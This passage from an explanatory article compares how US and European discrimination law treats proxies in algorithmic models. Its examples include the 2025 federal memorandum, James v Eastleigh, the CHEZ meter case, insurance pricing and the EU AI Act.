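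The federal government has taken the critics' side. On 29 July 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi sent all federal agencies a memorandum with guidance for recipients of federal money. Under the memorandum, as quoted by Hellman, neutral criteria that function as proxies are illegal if they are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of protected attributes. Its examples include "lived experience", "cultural competence" and targeting by geography.

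The memorandum is guidance and cannot settle the law, but an organisation that ignores it may put its federal funding at risk. If two colleges had the same preference for first-generation students and admitted the same people, only the one that adopted the preference for its racial effect would be at fault under the memorandum. A college that trained a model to find the race-neutral formula that best reproduced its old racial mix would find it especially hard to deny that purpose.

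The new credit rule also limits how lenders can openly use protected attributes to help people. Some lenders run special programmes for groups that have had trouble getting credit, and Rouzer says the rule prohibits certain types of these programmes.

### Is it lawful to use race to purge a model?

In the United States, using race data to remove the effects of racial proxies from a model is probably lawful in some settings, but this is largely untested. Yang and Dobbie defend the practice by arguing that the race data is used only in estimating the model, to keep race from affecting its predictions, so nobody gains or loses a place because of their race.

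*Ricci* gives this some support. The Court objected to New Haven's discarding exam results after seeing which candidates had done well, but it also said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to people of every race. Purging a model before using it resembles designing such a test, while scrapping a model because too few members of one group passed looks more like what New Haven did. Congress has banned adjusting employment test scores by race, but a purged model doesn't do this, since everyone's score comes from the same formula.

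Lending is a harder case because federal rules bar lenders from considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction, which a court might read to include building the model. A lender has more freedom to use estimated race to test a model for proxies than to train one.

The legally safest approach is to remove both favourable and adverse proxy effects. A firm that removed only the adverse ones would be choosing weights according to which group they help, which the July 2025 memorandum describes as unlawful. Kim's defence of race-aware design is therefore harder to sustain when the designer's only reason for a change is to benefit a particular group.

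### Direct discrimination in Europe and Britain

In Europe, direct discrimination does not require intent to discriminate, and a decision-maker generally cannot justify it. The classic British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). Peter James and his wife, both 61, went to a public swimming pool that was free for people of pension age. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so she swam free and he had to pay. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly by sex, because James would have got in free if he had been a woman. Under *Feeney*, the council's innocent motive would have been a defence.

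*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* derives a test for algorithms from cases like this. A model discriminates directly if it contains a criterion with an "inextricable link" to a protected attribute (a demanding form of proxy capacity) and that criterion significantly influences someone's less favourable treatment (proxy use). The test is meant to identify clear cases, and some algorithms that don't meet both conditions may still be unlawful on other grounds.

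The courts disagree about how close the link between a proxy and a protected attribute must be. British judges require exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute. The criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has the attribute, and the pool's rule affected only men aged 60 to 64. The Court of Justice of the European Union is more flexible. It ruled that an employer who bans only large, conspicuous religious or political symbols can discriminate directly, because some religions require a head covering, even though the ban also affects people who wear large political symbols. But in a case about extra identity checks for a bank customer born outside the EU, it held that country of birth alone does not reveal a person's ethnic origin.

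Statistical association alone would therefore not be enough. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* finds that, in a census dataset, people categorized as "husband" are almost always male and everyone born in Laos is recorded as Asian or a Pacific Islander. The first link is inextricable because a woman would not be called a husband. The second is based on 23 people, and a court that followed the ruling on country of birth would probably reject it.

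Several features together can be inextricably linked to a protected attribute even when no single one is. If a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year, attendance alone reveals little about a graduate's sex, but attendance and age together can reveal it exactly. No one knows how complicated a combination the courts would accept. A model that used a hundred habits might predict group membership almost perfectly, even if none of the habits depended on membership the way pregnancy depends on sex.

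Most proxies that models learn, such as postcodes, will count at most as indirect discrimination, which a firm can justify if it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means. The Dutch government classed its student grant checks as indirect discrimination when it apologised for them.

### Neighbourhoods in Bulgaria and Denmark

Treating a neighbourhood differently can still be direct discrimination if ethnic origin was the reason for choosing it. The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ hung its meters six or seven metres up, where customers couldn't read them, in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa. Elsewhere it put them at about eye level. The company said people in the district often tampered with meters. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper there who was not Roma, complained.

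The EU court ruled in 2015 that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin, which would make the discrimination direct. One piece of evidence was that the company had associated the tampering mainly with Roma people. If the discrimination was indirect, the company would have to show that no less offensive measure would have protected its meters.

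Nikolova is in a similar position to the group B drivers who pay a surcharge for their red cars. The ruling suggests that European law can also protect such drivers when the feature is a proxy for ethnic origin.

The court returned to the question in December 2025, in a case about a Danish housing law. The law requires housing associations to reduce the share of public family housing in certain deprived areas, which can mean evicting tenants. It applies where more than half the residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants, a category that covers many ethnic groups. Equally deprived areas with fewer such residents avoid these measures. The court ruled that such a law could be direct or indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, and left the Danish court to decide.

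### When a European proxy helps

The ban on direct discrimination protects advantaged and disadvantaged groups alike. In James, a man challenged a rule that favoured women, and the 2011 ruling on insurance premiums ended young women's discount.

The European Commission then issued guidelines that let insurers use features correlated with sex if these are risk factors in their own right. Car insurers may use engine size, for example, but not a driver's height or weight. In the simple model, this means β must not be zero, but insurers do not have to remove the proxy effect, γδ. The part of young women's discount that Aseervatham and colleagues traced to proxy effects could therefore survive the ban if the features were also risk factors themselves.

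EU law does treat help and harm differently in that it permits positive action, which means measures to prevent or make up for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. The EU's Court of Justice has set limits on these measures, mainly in cases about hiring women. Where women are under-represented, an employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man, as long as the preference isn't automatic and the employer considers each candidate's circumstances. It may not prefer someone clearly less qualified.

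Britain has similar rules. In 2019 an employment tribunal upheld a claim against Cheshire Police by a rejected candidate, a white heterosexual man. It found that the force had broken the rules by treating all 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified and then favouring those from under-represented groups.

A college that prefers first-generation students may not need this exception. Parents' education is not inextricably linked to ethnic origin, so the preference would at most discriminate indirectly against other applicants, and the college could justify it by pointing to educational disadvantage.

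The EU's AI Act places duties on those who build and use "high-risk" systems, including ones that screen job applicants, score borrowers or price life and health insurance. Developers will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them. The Act relies on existing law to determine which proxies are discriminatory. It also lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, which gives purging a clearer legal basis than it has in the United States. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

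### The two directions compared

| Rule | Harmful proxy found in training | Helpful proxy found in training | Neutral criterion chosen to help a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on intentional discrimination | Rarely unlawful | Rarely unlawful | Disputed; unlawful according to the 2025 memorandum |
| US disparate impact law | Needs a business justification | The same in principle, if another group loses | The same, but diversity may be a justification in New Jersey |
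| European direct discrimination | Unlawful if the link is inextricable | Unlawful if the link is inextricable | The same, unless it is valid positive action |
| European indirect discrimination | Needs justification | Needs justification | Needs justification, which reducing disadvantage can supply |

Formally, American law treats proxies that harm minorities and proxies that help them mostly alike. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that members of a majority group who sue for intentional discrimination at work face the same standard of proof as anyone else. But people seldom say they chose a criterion to harm a minority, whereas colleges and school boards often say they want a more diverse intake. Harmful proxies now mostly arise when a model is trained, without anyone intending them. A government that enforces only the ban on intentional discrimination will therefore find more to challenge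 in a school board's plan than in a lender's model, even if the model has a larger effect on who gets what. Private plaintiffs and the states can still bring disparate impact claims against the lender.

European law covers more unintended harm because victims can challenge indirect discrimination without proving motive. It also explicitly allows some measures that favour a disadvantaged group, but only if they were adopted to address a disadvantage. An insurer whose model happens to give such a group a discount has not adopted such a measure, so it would have to justify the discount to other customers like any other price difference.
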